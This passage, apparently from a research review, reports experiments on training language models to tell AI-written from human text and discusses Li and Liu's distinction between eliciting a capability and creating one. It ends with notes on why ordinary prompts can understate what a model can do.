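| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formality labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
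| Topic question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, although different models had written the AI texts in those sets. Random labels and the topic question had no comparable effect, so the gain came from the content of the labels. On the chat messages, however, $d'$ was 0.36 lower with correct labels than with random labels, and 0.62 lower than with the topic question.

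The model seems to have judged chat messages by the features that distinguish AI from human news. When Laubrock trained a probe on news texts in the base model and applied it to the chat messages, it also ranked the two classes the wrong way round. Its scores for individual messages correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. A probe trained on the chat messages themselves still separated them well after the tuning ($d'$ of 1.32, compared with 1.42 before), so the model had kept the information it needed for the chats but was using the wrong features.

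The extra judgements made up only 9% of the examples, and a far smaller share of the trained tokens because the loss on each judgement counted only the answer word. A tiny part of a data mix can therefore determine how a model uses what it represents. However, a dataset with correct labels for only one kind of text made the answers worse on another kind.

These results come from one small base model, and training updated only a small set of added weights. The training judgements had the same wording as the test, so the study can't show whether practice on explicit questions would change what a model does when nobody asks for a judgement. The study also doesn't explain the damage done by OLMo 2's original tuning, which training on the 20,000 conversations alone (about 2% of Tülu 3) did not reproduce.

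### Making behaviour likelier or extending what is within reach

Li and Liu propose a general distinction between eliciting a capability and creating one. They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce on a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours already in this set more likely, and creates one if it adds new behaviours to it.

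Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can each add a missing ability or bring out an unused one. Instruction tuning on a stronger model's solutions can introduce behaviours that the base model would practically never have produced, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only make rare successes common. A fair comparison of the two methods would therefore use successful answers selected using the reward as the instruction-tuning data, rather than ordinary demonstrations.

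The distinction is hard to apply because it depends on the budget, such as how many attempts the model is allowed. A language model gives almost every sequence of words some probability, so almost nothing is strictly out of reach. If a diagnosis takes five steps and the model has a one in ten chance of getting each right, it will complete all five about once in 100,000 attempts. Someone who samples a hundred attempts before training would say that training created the ability, while someone who samples a million would say that training elicited it. Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no single way to measure accessible support, and ask researchers to state the budget and the mechanism behind a gain.

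The gain that Li, Yuan and Xu reported on contest mathematics has the same ambiguity. The improved model found some solutions within 128 attempts that the original model did not, but the original might have found them too with 10,000 attempts.

Laubrock's training study is hard to classify for a different reason. Training on correct labels brought out differences between human and AI news that the model already represented. But it also taught the model which features went with the answer "AI", which a plain word-frequency classifier can also learn from labelled texts. One could reasonably say that the training elicited a representation and taught a judgement.

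### What ordinary prompts measure

An evaluation that uses only generic prompts, such as "What happened to our footbridge?", estimates how often an ordinary user would get a sound diagnosis. For someone choosing a model, that may be the most useful number. But a low score doesn't prove that the model can't make the diagnosis, and a developer who treats it as a measure of capability may try to teach the model something it can already do. Testing the model again on the same problems with an explicit instruction, solved examples and light training would give a better estimate of capability, though still a lower limit.

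Even a model's yes-or-no answers to a direct question can understate what it can do. In pilot work for Laubrock's study, Claude Opus 4.6 judged the chat messages, some of which it had written. It labelled no more than 14% of its own messages as AI with any version of the prompt. Yet its confidence ratings put 69–90% of pairs of human and AI messages in the correct order, depending on the prompt.
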